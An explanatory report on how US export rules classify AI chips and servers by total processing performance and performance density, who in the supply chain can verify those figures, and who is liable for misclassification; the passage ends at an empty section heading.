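# Export classification of AI chips and servers when only the chip designer has the performance data

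## Export classification and the companies that make and ship an AI chip

Export classification means deciding which entry on a government's control list, if any, describes an item. This is routine for most goods but harder for the chips that train and run AI models, because the United States defines its entries for these chips by performance figures, and many of the companies that ship them had no part in designing them.

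A reseller in California wants to sell a used server with eight AI chips to a buyer in Jakarta. Before exporting the server, the reseller has to state its classification, which largely determines whether the export needs a licence. The classification depends on the chips' total processing performance (TPP), a measure of their peak computing power. The label on the chassis gives a model number, a serial number and a power rating, but not TPP. A benchmark would show how fast one program ran on the server rather than the peak that the rule counts. A second figure, performance density, also requires the area of the silicon, which is under a heat sink. The reseller therefore asks the manufacturer for both figures.

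That is the official advice as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, gives exporters three options in its guide *Classify your item*. They can get the classification from the item's manufacturer, producer or developer, classify the item themselves if they understand the technology, or request an official classification from BIS. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff to try the vendor first, since vendors typically know the most about their own products, and provides a draft email for the request.

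This works well enough for a laboratory instrument or an AI chip from a famous company. It works much less well when the vendor is a design firm that no company further along the supply chain has dealt with before, and when a low performance figure would let that firm sell in a market otherwise closed to it. BIS concluded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that companies trying to divert chips may misstate performance in ways that a manufacturer would struggle to detect, and added that the risk "is not hypothetical".

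### The control list and its codes

A control list names the goods, software and technology whose export a government wants to be able to restrict. The American list for commercial and dual-use items (civilian products with military uses) is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first character is a digit for the broad category, the second is a letter for the type of product, and the last three identify the entry.

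The entries that matter most here are 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain them. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for physical goods, D for software, E for technology). The know-how for producing a 3A090 chip therefore has a separate code, 3E001. Within 3A090, paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, .b covers a band below them, and .c covers the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor in most data-centre AI chips.

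Some chips and servers already belong to another entry, often because they encrypt data. Such an item keeps that entry's code with a ".z" paragraph added, for example 5A992.z, and faces much the same controls as a 4A090 server. A reseller who doesn't find "4A090" on a specification sheet therefore can't conclude that the machine is unrestricted.

A chip below the 3A090 thresholds falls under a less restrictive entry such as 3A991, or under EAR99, the label for items that the EAR covers but no entry describes. Companies can export EAR99 items to most places without a licence, so whether a chip meets a threshold can make a large financial difference.

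BIS created both entries on 7 October 2022, in a rule that required a licence to send chips above a performance threshold to China. It then learned that some chips outside 3A090 could train AI models nearly as well as those the entry covered. In October 2023 it rewrote 3A090 to use TPP and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that are also on either of two lists of closer partners (BIS, 2023). (D:5 is the list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China.) In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the requirement worldwide for the most powerful chips, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for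 applications to send certain chips to China and Macau, though exporters still have to apply. The latest change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, which formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the new rule restores the earlier requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

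Reading the regulations alone would have misled anyone trying to follow this. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Regional stability* section, the government's continuously updated online text of the relevant rule, still showed the worldwide requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing a year earlier. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

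### When a shipment needs a licence

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* lists four things that decide the matter: classification, destination, end use and end user. To see how they combine, suppose the server in California is a 4A090 item with chips in the top band.

- **To an Indonesian company in Jakarta:** the sale needs a licence because of the destination alone.
- **To the Jakarta office of a company with its headquarters in the United States:** the November 2026 rule makes an exception, provided that the exporter reports the transaction.
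- **To a German company in Frankfurt:** the destination triggers nothing.
- **To the Frankfurt subsidiary of a company based in Beijing:** the sale needs a licence. The requirement follows companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country wherever they operate. It dates from November 2023, but exporters had grown unsure whether it survived the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.
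- **To a Frankfurt data centre that will rent computing power to that Beijing company:** since 19 November 2026 the sale needs a licence if the exporter knows of the plan and the rented power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.

The government also keeps lists of named parties. Some cannot receive any US exports. The International Trade Administration warns that exports to others need a licence even when the ECCN and destination would not normally require one.

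If the same server had a less strict classification, none of the licence requirements listed above would apply, leaving only the checks on named parties and forbidden uses. An exporter can investigate its buyer carefully and still ship unlawfully because it classified the server using a wrong performance figure.

### Why US rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan or South Korea, and many never enter the United States. American export rules cover them because of the tools used to make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it derives from certain American technology or software and meets further conditions.

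An item can have this ancestry in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified technology or software, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines as the immediate product of using that technology or software. Or it may come from a plant that is itself such a direct product, or that has a "major component" that is one. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built with the specified US technology is therefore enough to bring a factory's output within this part of the rule. BIS holds that nobody can produce advanced chips without US technology, software and tools, so there is rarely doubt that an AI chip from a leading foundry has this ancestry.

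The version of the rule for advanced computing has two more conditions. The item must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related .z paragraphs, and it must be going to a destination the rule covers. The destination condition now excludes almost nothing. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* widened it to items "destined to any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this scope when it rescinded most of the rest of that rule. A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence, as with the sale to the German company.

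That last condition makes the rule circular. Whether the rule covers a Taiwanese-made chip depends on the chip's classification, which depends on its performance, and the foundry may have only its customer's word for that figure. A designer who understates the figure avoids needing a licence and, unless another provision applies, such as the separate product rules for listed companies, also appears to take the chip outside US jurisdiction altogether.

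### From designer to exporter

Three legal terms describe a chip's movements. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. The regulations also use the phrase "exported from abroad" when a foreign-made item leaves the country where it was made. An in-country transfer changes the end user or end use within one foreign country.

Suppose that a chip designer in California designed the chips in the reseller's server. Its engineers chose the number of arithmetic units, the number formats they handle and the clock speed, so the designer had the performance figures before any chips were made. It sent its foundry in Taiwan an order for wafers and a layout file, which describes the geometry of every layer of the chip. Sending that file abroad was already an export of technology, whether or not it needed a licence.

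The foundry made masks from the layout, used them to print wafers that each carried dozens of large dies, and handed on the finished wafers. It knew the manufacturing process and the size of the die. It also held the layout, but BIS found that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and that working out performance from such a file is difficult in any case.

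The wafers went to a packaging company, often called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). If its plant was in Malaysia, the shipment from Taiwan was a reexport, and Malaysia has been on the licensing list since November 2026. BIS has kept a licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, meant for shipments within the production chain. The packaging company cut the wafers into dies, mounted the dies beside HBM from a memory maker, perhaps one in South Korea, and tested the result with a program that the designer would normally have supplied.

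Packaging can change the classification. BIS describes a customer who orders a modest-looking die from a foundry, then hires a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds. A foundry that does not control the packaging cannot see that second step. The packaging company sees what goes into the package, but it did not design the die and relies on others for much of its information about it.

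The integrator, which builds boards and servers, came next. It received packaged chips, a datasheet and, usually, an ECCN from the supplier, but had neither the layout nor the wafer. The product it sold was a new item that needed its own classification, which the integrator had to derive from the chips inside. A distributor then bought the servers in sealed boxes, with the ECCN on a price list or an invoice. Suppliers may also pass along a certificate, based on a model BIS publishes, stating that their product would be subject to the EAR under the direct product rules. Signing it is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as the only check a buyer needs to make.

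The distributor or reseller has the Jakarta firm's address and order, and perhaps some idea of who owns it. The designer may never hear of the firm. Companies at opposite ends of the supply chain therefore hold the information needed for a correct licensing decision, which depends on both the chip's performance and the buyer.

Any company in the chain can be the exporter. Here the server spent some years in a Californian data centre before the reseller bought it, so its sale to Jakarta is an export and the reseller is the exporter. If the reseller had kept its stock in Singapore, the same sale would be a reexport. If the buyer in Jakarta later sells the server to another firm in the city, that is an in-country transfer. The new licence requirement for Indonesia covers both shipments to the country and transfers within it.

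In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein traces BIS's position on remote use of servers to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which held that the EAR did not cover the provision of computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips that could not be shipped to it without a licence. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap through controls on the hardware. If a data centre abroad begins to supply a company based in China or another D:5 country with more than the threshold amount of computing power, the change of use can require a licence even though no machine has moved. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. The threshold is a sum of TPP, so the operator too needs the designer's figure.

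## The performance figures, how they are calculated and who can know them

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Total processing performance (TPP) is the peak rate at which it could do this, weighted by the bit length of the numbers. The calculation is simple, but the inputs are harder to obtain, and the designer can still change some of them after the chip is made.

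### From operations per second to TPP

BIS gives the formula in its technical notes to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is one step in which the chip multiplies A by B and adds C. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps the chip could perform each second. The 2 is there because datasheets, by industry convention, count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A datasheet figure in TOPS or teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second, on whole numbers or floating-point numbers) therefore usually already includes the 2, and the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers.

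Weighting operations by bit length makes sense because a circuit that does one 16-bit multiplication per cycle can often do two 8-bit ones instead, and the weighting gives both the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

Chips tend to add up the products in a longer format than the one they multiply in, to limit rounding errors. The bit length used to calculate TPP is that of the multiplication's inputs, not the sum. If the inputs differ in length, the longer one counts, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers has a bit length of 16. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them up.

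TPP uses a chip's "dense" rate, which excludes any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. Many trained AI models contain a lot of zeros, and some chips can skip these multiplications. Nvidia's recent chips double their peak rate this way when the zeros follow a certain pattern, and the advertised speed is often this doubled rate.

A TPP calculation can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Someone who uses the sparse rate, or doubles a figure that already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, gets twice the true TPP. If a designer quotes multiply-accumulates instead of operations, a reader who misses this gets half the true value. For example, 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 8 bits is a TPP of 4,800, but reading the figure as operations gives 2,400.

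### Performance density and the thresholds

A limit on TPP alone would leave an obvious gap, because a customer could buy four small chips in place of one large one. 3A090 therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. The thresholds are:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
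| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

This is the text BIS published in February 2025. The November 2026 rule amended the same part of the regulations, but BIS's summary mentions no change to the thresholds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the BIS rule that introduced the .a and .b structure, reports that the agency worked extensively on the parameters with its technical advisory committees, through which it consults industry.

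Paragraph .b.2 adds only chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are already in .a, and .b.1 already covers the range from 2,400 to 4,800 with a lower minimum density. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are in none of these paragraphs.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 would have a density of 6.7 on a 600 mm² die, which puts it in .a. On a 700 mm² die, the density would fall to 5.7 and the chip would move to .b. To leave .b by area alone, the designer would need more than 2,500 mm² of silicon, roughly three times the largest die that standard lithography machines can print.

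The applicable die area includes every logic die made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that the leading foundries adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation. The whole die counts, including caches and input-output circuits that do no AI arithmetic, so a designer can lower the performance density by adding silicon that contributes nothing to TPP. Memory dies and logic dies made with older, planar processes don't count.

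The definition of applicable die area leaves two cases unresolved. Newer HBM stacks may have a base die made on a non-planar logic process, and BIS doesn't say in its notes whether such a base is a "logic die". If all of a chip's logic is planar, its applicable area is zero, so its performance density can't be calculated and only the TPP threshold of 4,800 clearly applies.

Classification also depends on the market a chip is meant for. Under a note to the entry, neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A gaming graphics chip below that threshold can therefore have a density of 8 and still fall outside 3A090.

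Nobody can measure what a chip was designed for, so the evidence consists of documents. In corrections to the 2023 rule, BIS (2024) specified what exporters must submit to use Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception that lets them send certain chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries after notifying BIS. The notice must state the TPP and performance density and include a datasheet or other document that shows the design goal and how the chip is marketed. BIS then has 25 days to tell the exporter whether it needs a licence after all.

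The designer normally writes those documents, but an integrator might also put gaming cards in a rack and advertise the result to data centres. The note doesn't specify whose marketing counts.

### The peak, the brochure and the benchmark

A chip's performance can mean the rate it could theoretically reach, the rate its maker advertises or the rate somebody measures. BIS uses the first two in consecutive sentences of its notes. MacTOPS is "to be calculated at its maximum value theoretically possible". It is also "assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in annual or brochure", where "annual" is presumably a misprint for "a manual".

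The natural reading is that the theoretical maximum is the legal standard and the maker's highest claim is the accepted evidence of it. Benchmark results normally fall short of that maximum because a chip's arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. An exporter therefore can't use a benchmark result to bring a chip below a threshold, though a result can raise the figure. A chip that sustains 650 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of at least 5,200, even if its maker claims less.

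The notes are less clear about what happens when the maker's claim is too low. "Assumed" could mean that an exporter may rely on the brochure. It could also mean only that BIS will hold a maker to its highest claim, in which case a low figure in the brochure wouldn't prove that the chip's performance is low. The sentence about the theoretical maximum favours the second reading, since a false claim doesn't change what the chip can do. But the notes give outsiders no way to work out the maximum without the claim. The word "manufacturer" is also awkward, because the company that publishes the brochure is usually the designer, while the foundry that physically makes the chip publishes nothing about its performance.

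Peak performance is even harder to determine for field-programmable logic devices, which 3A090 covers along with graphics processors, neural processors and custom chips. The customer configures the device's circuits after buying it, so its peak rate depends on how many multipliers someone could fit on it. The figure in the brochure is the designer's estimate of that rate.

BIS itself gets the TPP figure from the applicant. According to an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules, anyone applying for a licence to export AI hardware had to state the aggregate TPP of each item, which for a server is the sum of its chips' TPP. The regulations encouraged applicants to include supporting information for the calculation but did not require it.

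### A chip far above the line and a chip just below it

Nvidia's H100, one of the most widely used data-centre AI chips, is an easy case. The usual figures for its fastest version are 989.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and a die area of 814 mm².

- **TPP:** 989.4 × 16 = 15,830
- **Performance density:** 15,830 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The 8-bit rate is twice as high and gives the same TPP. The chip's TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold, so nobody handling the chip needs a precise figure to classify it there. The advertised rate would have to be too high by a factor of three to change the classification.

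To take the same die out of 3A090 entirely, a designer would have to bring its TPP below 2,400. That means fewer than 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the original rate. The density would then be just under 3, which is below the 3.2 in .b.2. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, has a rating of about 148 trillion. (The US government later required a licence for the H20 anyway.)

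The RTX 4090 D is much closer to a threshold. Nvidia introduced this graphics card for China after the October 2023 rule, using a cut-down version of the chip in its RTX 4090. The card has 114 active processor blocks, each of which can perform 2,048 dense 8-bit operations per clock cycle. Its stated boost clock is 2.52 GHz, or 2.52 billion cycles per second.

- **Operations per second:** 114 × 2,048 × 2.52 billion = 588.3 trillion
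- **TPP:** 588.3 × 8 = 4,707

The card's TPP is 93 points, or about 2%, below the 4,800 threshold. It would reach the threshold with a clock of 2.57 GHz, or exceed it with three more active blocks at its current clock. The die has enough blocks for this, with 144 in total, and Nvidia enables 128 of them in the ordinary RTX 4090, which has the same stated clock and a TPP of about 5,285.

The result therefore depends on two settings that Nvidia chooses and publishes. The clock speed is the less certain of the two, because graphics cards adjust it continually and many run above the stated boost clock when they are cool enough. At 2.6 GHz, the card's TPP would be 4,856. Whether that figure would count depends on the two sentences in BIS's notes. Nvidia advertises 2.52 GHz, but the "maximum value theoretically possible" may be higher, and BIS doesn't define the maximum clock.

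The classification also depends on the card's intended market. Its die measures about 609 mm², so its performance density is about 7.7, well over the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a.2. 3A090.a would cover the card at its present speed if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. It does not, because the card is a consumer product with a TPP below 4,800.

Reaching the 4,800 threshold would not necessarily have ruled out sales to China. Consumer chips at or above that level can qualify for the NAC exception, so Nvidia could have notified BIS and waited for an answer, but the decision to sell would no longer have been Nvidia's alone.

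It is easy to make a 2% error by accident with a chip like this, and hard to detect a deliberate error of that size. To get a chip under the threshold, a designer could understate the clock speed or the number of active blocks, leave a fast number format out of the datasheet, or describe the chip as a product for desktop computers. If the chip's TPP is below 4,800, overstating the die area would also help.

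### What each company can find out

BIS has taken a position on who can verify two of the facts that affect classification, but not the others. It considers the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology) "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and it considers the transistor count verifiable by the foundry and the packaging company together. What each company can know about the other facts has to be inferred from what it handles.

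| Input | Designer | Foundry | Packaging company | Integrator or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units on the die | Knows | Might estimate from the layout, if its contract allows | Relies on the designer | Relies on published figures |
| Disabled units | Decides | Cannot tell from the layout | May learn from the test program | Can read the published number of active units and check it roughly with software |
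| Clock limit | Sets it | Can estimate what the silicon could reach, but not the limit the designer will set | Sees the speeds in the test program | Can read the stated clock and observe the actual one |
| Supported number formats | Knows | Hard to work out from the layout | Sees only what the test program exercises | Can try the documented formats |
| Die area | Knows | Knows | Can measure | Can measure after opening the package |
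| Process node | Knows | Knows | Can ask the foundry | Relies on published figures or a laboratory |
| Transistor count | Knows | Can estimate | Can ask the foundry about each die, then add up the package | Relies on published figures |
| HBM in the package | Knows | Knows only if it also does the packaging | Knows | Can read the datasheet or open the package |
| "Designed or marketed for" data centres | Knows its own plans | Relies on the designer | Relies on the designer | Can read the marketing, and may add its own |

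The table includes transistor count and HBM because BIS uses them as substitutes for TPP and performance density when a foundry can't rely on the designer. Neither is used to calculate those two figures. The process node does affect performance density, because it determines whether the die's area counts.

The layout, the test program and the settings that disable parts of a die normally stay secret for the life of the product. The peak rate, stated clock, number of active units and supported formats are public but unverified. For a well-known product, these figures are probably not overstated, because customers pay for speed and complain if they get less than the datasheet promised. But a designer trying to avoid export controls would understate the figures, and customers don't complain about getting more speed than they were promised.

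A firm that orders a custom chip for a single customer may not publish a datasheet. The buyer of an H100 can compare the supplier's figures with published reviews and benchmarks, but a packaging company that receives unfamiliar wafers has only the order form and whatever the designer sent with it.

Other facts can be measured once the chip is finished. A laboratory can open the package, measure the dies and check for HBM beside them, and software can record clock speeds and rates of calculation. But the foundry has to decide whether it may ship the wafers before anyone has packaged the dies or run an AI program on them.

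Paragraph 3A991.f of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as it stood online in August 2026, covers custom chips when the manufacturer does not know their function, or does not know the control status of the equipment they will go into. Such a chip falls under the paragraph if it has more than 144 terminals, which anyone can count from the outside, or a typical "basic propagation delay time" (roughly, the time a signal takes to pass through a basic circuit) of less than 0.4 nanoseconds. The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, so a manufacturer's lack of knowledge has mild consequences there. The consequences are much more serious under 3A090, and applying its thresholds requires the knowledge that a manufacturer can lack under 3A991.f.

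### Why the layout file does not settle the matter

A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count, though not necessarily its performance, from the layout file, which is usually in a format called GDS. This file gives the foundry the most complete description of the die of any company except the designer. Software can find the transistors in it because each one has a recognisable pattern of overlapping shapes. BIS accepts that foundries can use standard design verification tools to make this estimate.

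Calculating TPP from the transistors is much harder. An analyst would have to trace the wiring and work out which groups of transistors are multipliers. It helps that AI chips repeat the same blocks many times, but design software often mixes the gates of one multiplier with those of its neighbours, and the file doesn't have to include labels for what each part does. The analyst would then have to establish which number formats each block accepts and how many operations it completes per cycle in each format.

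Even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal the clock speed at which the designer intends to sell the chip. A foundry could use its knowledge of its own process to estimate how fast signals would get through the slowest part of the circuit, but the result depends on voltage and temperature. The designer may also choose a lower speed to save power or to stay below a threshold. For a chip as close to the threshold as the RTX 4090 D, an estimate that was off by 3% could put it on the wrong side.

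The layout also shows blocks that the finished product does not use. Designers disable some because they are faulty and others to create a cheaper model. They can disable them after fabrication by blowing tiny fuses on the die or through the software that controls it. Someone who counted all 144 blocks in the RTX 4090's layout and assumed a clock of 2.52 GHz would calculate a TPP of about 5,945. The ordinary card's TPP is 5,285 and the Chinese version's is 4,707, so the same layout is consistent with products on both sides of the threshold.

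A foundry could calculate an upper bound from the file by assuming that every block works and that the clock is as fast as the process allows. That would be useful for a small chip. If the upper bound were a TPP of 800, the foundry could stop worrying about that die, provided that nobody later combined several of them in one package. For a large chip, the bound would often be above the threshold, and the foundry would still have to ask the designer how many blocks it planned to enable.

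Contracts may prevent the foundry from trying to reconstruct what a circuit does from its layout, a problem that BIS has acknowledged. A layout contains much of what makes a chip company's product worth buying, and the foundry may also be working for that company's competitors. The company therefore has good reason to limit the foundry to what manufacturing requires, such as checking that the shapes are printable and preparing the masks.

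This obstacle seems weaker than the technical one. A large foundry could insist in its contracts on the right to examine layouts for export compliance, or a government could make that right a condition of shipping. But the foundry still would not learn the clock speed or the number of disabled blocks from the layouts. This supports BIS's conclusion in January 2025 that controls would work better if they used facts a foundry can verify, such as the process node and the transistor count.

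Under the November 2026 rule, foundries can no longer assume a design's performance from the customer's specifications, according to Morales (2026) in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. Part of that restriction dates from January 2025, when BIS began to let foundries rely on a designer's attestation only if the designer was on its approved list or met conditions, including ones on location and reporting, that a company based in China could not meet. The new rule leaves foundries with fewer alternatives when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. Morales writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers. The chips at risk include ones for phones, televisions and cars.

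## Who must classify a chip, and who answers for a mistake

Under the EAR, the company that ships a chip or server must classify it correctly, even when someone else supplied the performance figure. If that figure is wrong, the shipper can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know or suspect the error. The designer has fewer duties unless it is also the exporter, but it can be liable if it lies.

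### The exporter's duty

The basic provision, BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, requires everyone who takes part in a transaction subject to the EAR to comply with the regulations. The exporter "must determine licensing authority", which means deciding whether the shipment needs a licence, qualifies for an exception or can go without either. That decision requires a classification, although the quoted sentence doesn't mention one. An exporter may hire a freight forwarder or another agent to do the work, but delegation "does not in and of itself relieve anyone of responsibility for compliance".

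For a shipment from the United States, the exporter is normally the "U.S. principal party in interest", broadly the American party that benefits most from the sale. In the example of the used server, that is the Californian reseller. If the buyer in Jakarta agreed in writing to take over the licensing decision, the shipment would be a "routed export transaction" under the EAR, and the buyer's American agent would become the exporter. The reseller would then have to give the buyer or its agent, on request, the correct ECCN or enough technical information to determine it.

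This duty to share information applies only to routed transactions. If the designer sold the server to a Californian data centre years ago, § 758.3 doesn't require the designer to tell a later owner anything. The section also doesn't give a foundry in Taiwan a right to its customer's performance data, even though the foundry has to comply with the EAR when it ships the chips.

Older guidance took a broader view of who is responsible. In an archived page for freight forwarders, BIS said that anyone with information, authority or duties that bear on an export has legal responsibility under the EAR. A designer has relevant information, but the page didn't explain how to divide responsibility between a company that has the information and one that arranges the shipment. Another archived BIS page, *Exporter's Responsibility*, was more specific and made anyone who exports without a licence or an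 exception responsible for establishing that the shipment needed neither.

An exporter can get an ECCN in three ways: ask the maker, classify the item itself or ask BIS. The exporter keeps the duty to classify the item even if it asks the maker. BIS tells exporters to check a maker's ECCN against the current control list, because codes change. In an older version of this advice, *What is an ECCN?*, BIS told exporters to review the code "to be sure you are in agreement". An exporter needs the figures behind the code to judge whether it agrees.

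### How the designer's answer reaches the exporter

Customers can usually look up the ECCN of a well-known product. Many large vendors publish lists of part numbers and their ECCNs, and BIS keeps a directory of companies that have volunteered such information. For a less familiar product, the exporter emails the vendor's trade compliance department and gets back a code, perhaps with a datasheet. A foundry making a custom chip may have only the information the designer put in its order.

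Vendors are careful about what they promise. Intel lists ECCNs in its online processor specifications, but for years it has attached a notice that they are for information only. Under that notice, the importer or exporter is responsible for determining the correct classification, and anyone who uses Intel's codes has no recourse to Intel if they are wrong. This is reasonable for Intel, which can't know what a customer has done to a product or when the customer will ship it.

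The code then passes to people who have even less information to check it against. In its *USPPI Export Responsibility Info Sheet* (2025), the freight forwarder Mainfreight asks the American seller for the ECCN, the licence or exception code, and the value of the goods. The forwarder can copy these details into the electronic declaration that many exports from the United States require, so a vendor's informal answer can become a statement to the US government.

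Sellers usually pass on a chip's classification without the calculation behind it. A buyer who sees "3A991" on an invoice can't tell what TPP it was based on, who calculated it or which version of the rules they used. The version matters because a rule change can give the same chip a different code. Nvidia built the A800 for China after the October 2022 rule, and kept it outside 3A090 by slowing the connections between chips. Its peak of 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 4,992, so the October 2023 rewrite moved it into 3A090.a. A code that was correct on a distributor's September 2023 price list could therefore have been wrong by the end of November.

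### What the model certificate covers

BIS publishes a model certificate in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*. Any company in a supply chain can give a certificate to the next company or request one from the company before it. The authorised official who signs it names the customer, describes the item and selects the foreign direct product rules that apply. The official also attests that the item is subject to the EAR if a future transaction falls within the destinations, uses or users those rules cover. One certificate can cover several companies that work together on production, and anyone who relies on a certificate has to keep it.

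The model is narrower than a buyer might assume:

- **It doesn't state a classification.** The standard text has no place for an ECCN, TPP or performance density, though companies may add them.
- **It only works in one direction.** The official attests that the EAR would apply. A designer that claims its chip is below the thresholds has no standard text to sign, and the lack of a certificate doesn't show that the EAR don't apply.
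- **The official attests only to the best of his or her "knowledge".** An official who has been given a false figure can sign in good faith.
- **It doesn't replace the buyer's own checks.** BIS states that obtaining one leaves the duty of due diligence in place.

For AI chips, the certificate is circular in the same way as the advanced computing rule, because the official has to know the classification before signing. A company that wrongly believes its chip has a TPP of 1,500 has no reason to issue the certificate for that rule.

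The model's paragraph on advanced computing was also out of date. In late August 2026, it still described the older, shorter list of destinations, although the rule had applied worldwide since January 2025. A company that copied it word for word would therefore have certified a narrower rule than the one in force.

A certificate is still useful. BIS offers a model certificate partly to help companies resolve doubts about whether an item is subject to the EAR. A signed statement is evidence that the buyer asked, and it identifies someone who may have to explain the answer later. If the supplier also made a contractual promise, the buyer may be able to recover its losses, though it would still owe any penalty to the government.

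### Liability without knowledge

A company can break the EAR in three broad states of mind, with different consequences.

A company can owe a civil penalty even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that its classification was wrong. BIS noted in its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2015) that it can impose administrative penalties "when there is no willful intent", which lets it bring many more cases than criminal prosecutors can. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose civil penalties under the export law of the time without proving that the exporter knew of the violation.

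Some offences depend on knowledge, which the EAR define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. An exporter that stops asking questions because it expects an unwelcome answer may therefore "know" the answer in law. One such offence is selling, moving or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A reseller that learns after delivery that a server needed a licence can't simply keep servicing it.

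The most serious case is a willful violation, which can lead to criminal prosecution.

BIS uses the term "red flag" for a sign that something may be wrong with a transaction. Many of its traditional examples concern the buyer, such as a customer whose business has no use for the product. Since October 2023 it has also listed red flags about the chip itself, including one based on the number of transistors. According to BIS, an exporter that sees a red flag has to investigate, and if it can't resolve the doubt, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

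Under BIS's long-standing guidance on knowing one's customer, exporters have no duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or a specific requirement. This rule was easiest to apply to a customer's account of where goods were going and why. A foundry's customer is often the chip's designer, so the same company supplies both the account of the end use and the technical figures. A foundry that saw no red flag has a good argument that it lacked knowledge, but it can still be civilly liable if the chip needed a licence.

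It isn't clear what should count as a red flag in a performance figure. A TPP 2% below a threshold may be only a weak sign, because honest companies also design to the limit, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090 D. A stronger sign would be a mismatch that the exporter could see for itself, such as HBM on a chip that the designer describes as a controller for household appliances.

### False statements and the designer's own liability

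The EAR also prohibit false or misleading statements to the US government. The ban covers statements made "indirectly through any other person", according to BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) with the thermal camera maker FLIR Systems. A designer could therefore break the rule if it gives an exporter a false ECCN and expects the exporter to use it in a US export declaration.

The ban is harder to apply when a chip goes from a foundry in Taiwan to a buyer in China. If the foundry believes that no licence is necessary, it may have no reason to send any statement to the US government. BIS could instead accuse the designer of causing the foundry's violation, which is itself an offence. That charge is straightforward in principle, but much less useful against a shell company that has no assets and is based in a country that won't help with the investigation.

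A company's statements to the government also remain in effect after it makes them. The company has to notify BIS in writing as soon as it receives information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to see that a material fact has changed or may change. A reseller that put "3A991" on an export declaration should revisit that declaration if it later sees benchmark results that are impossible for a chip below the 3A090 thresholds.

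### What a mistake can cost

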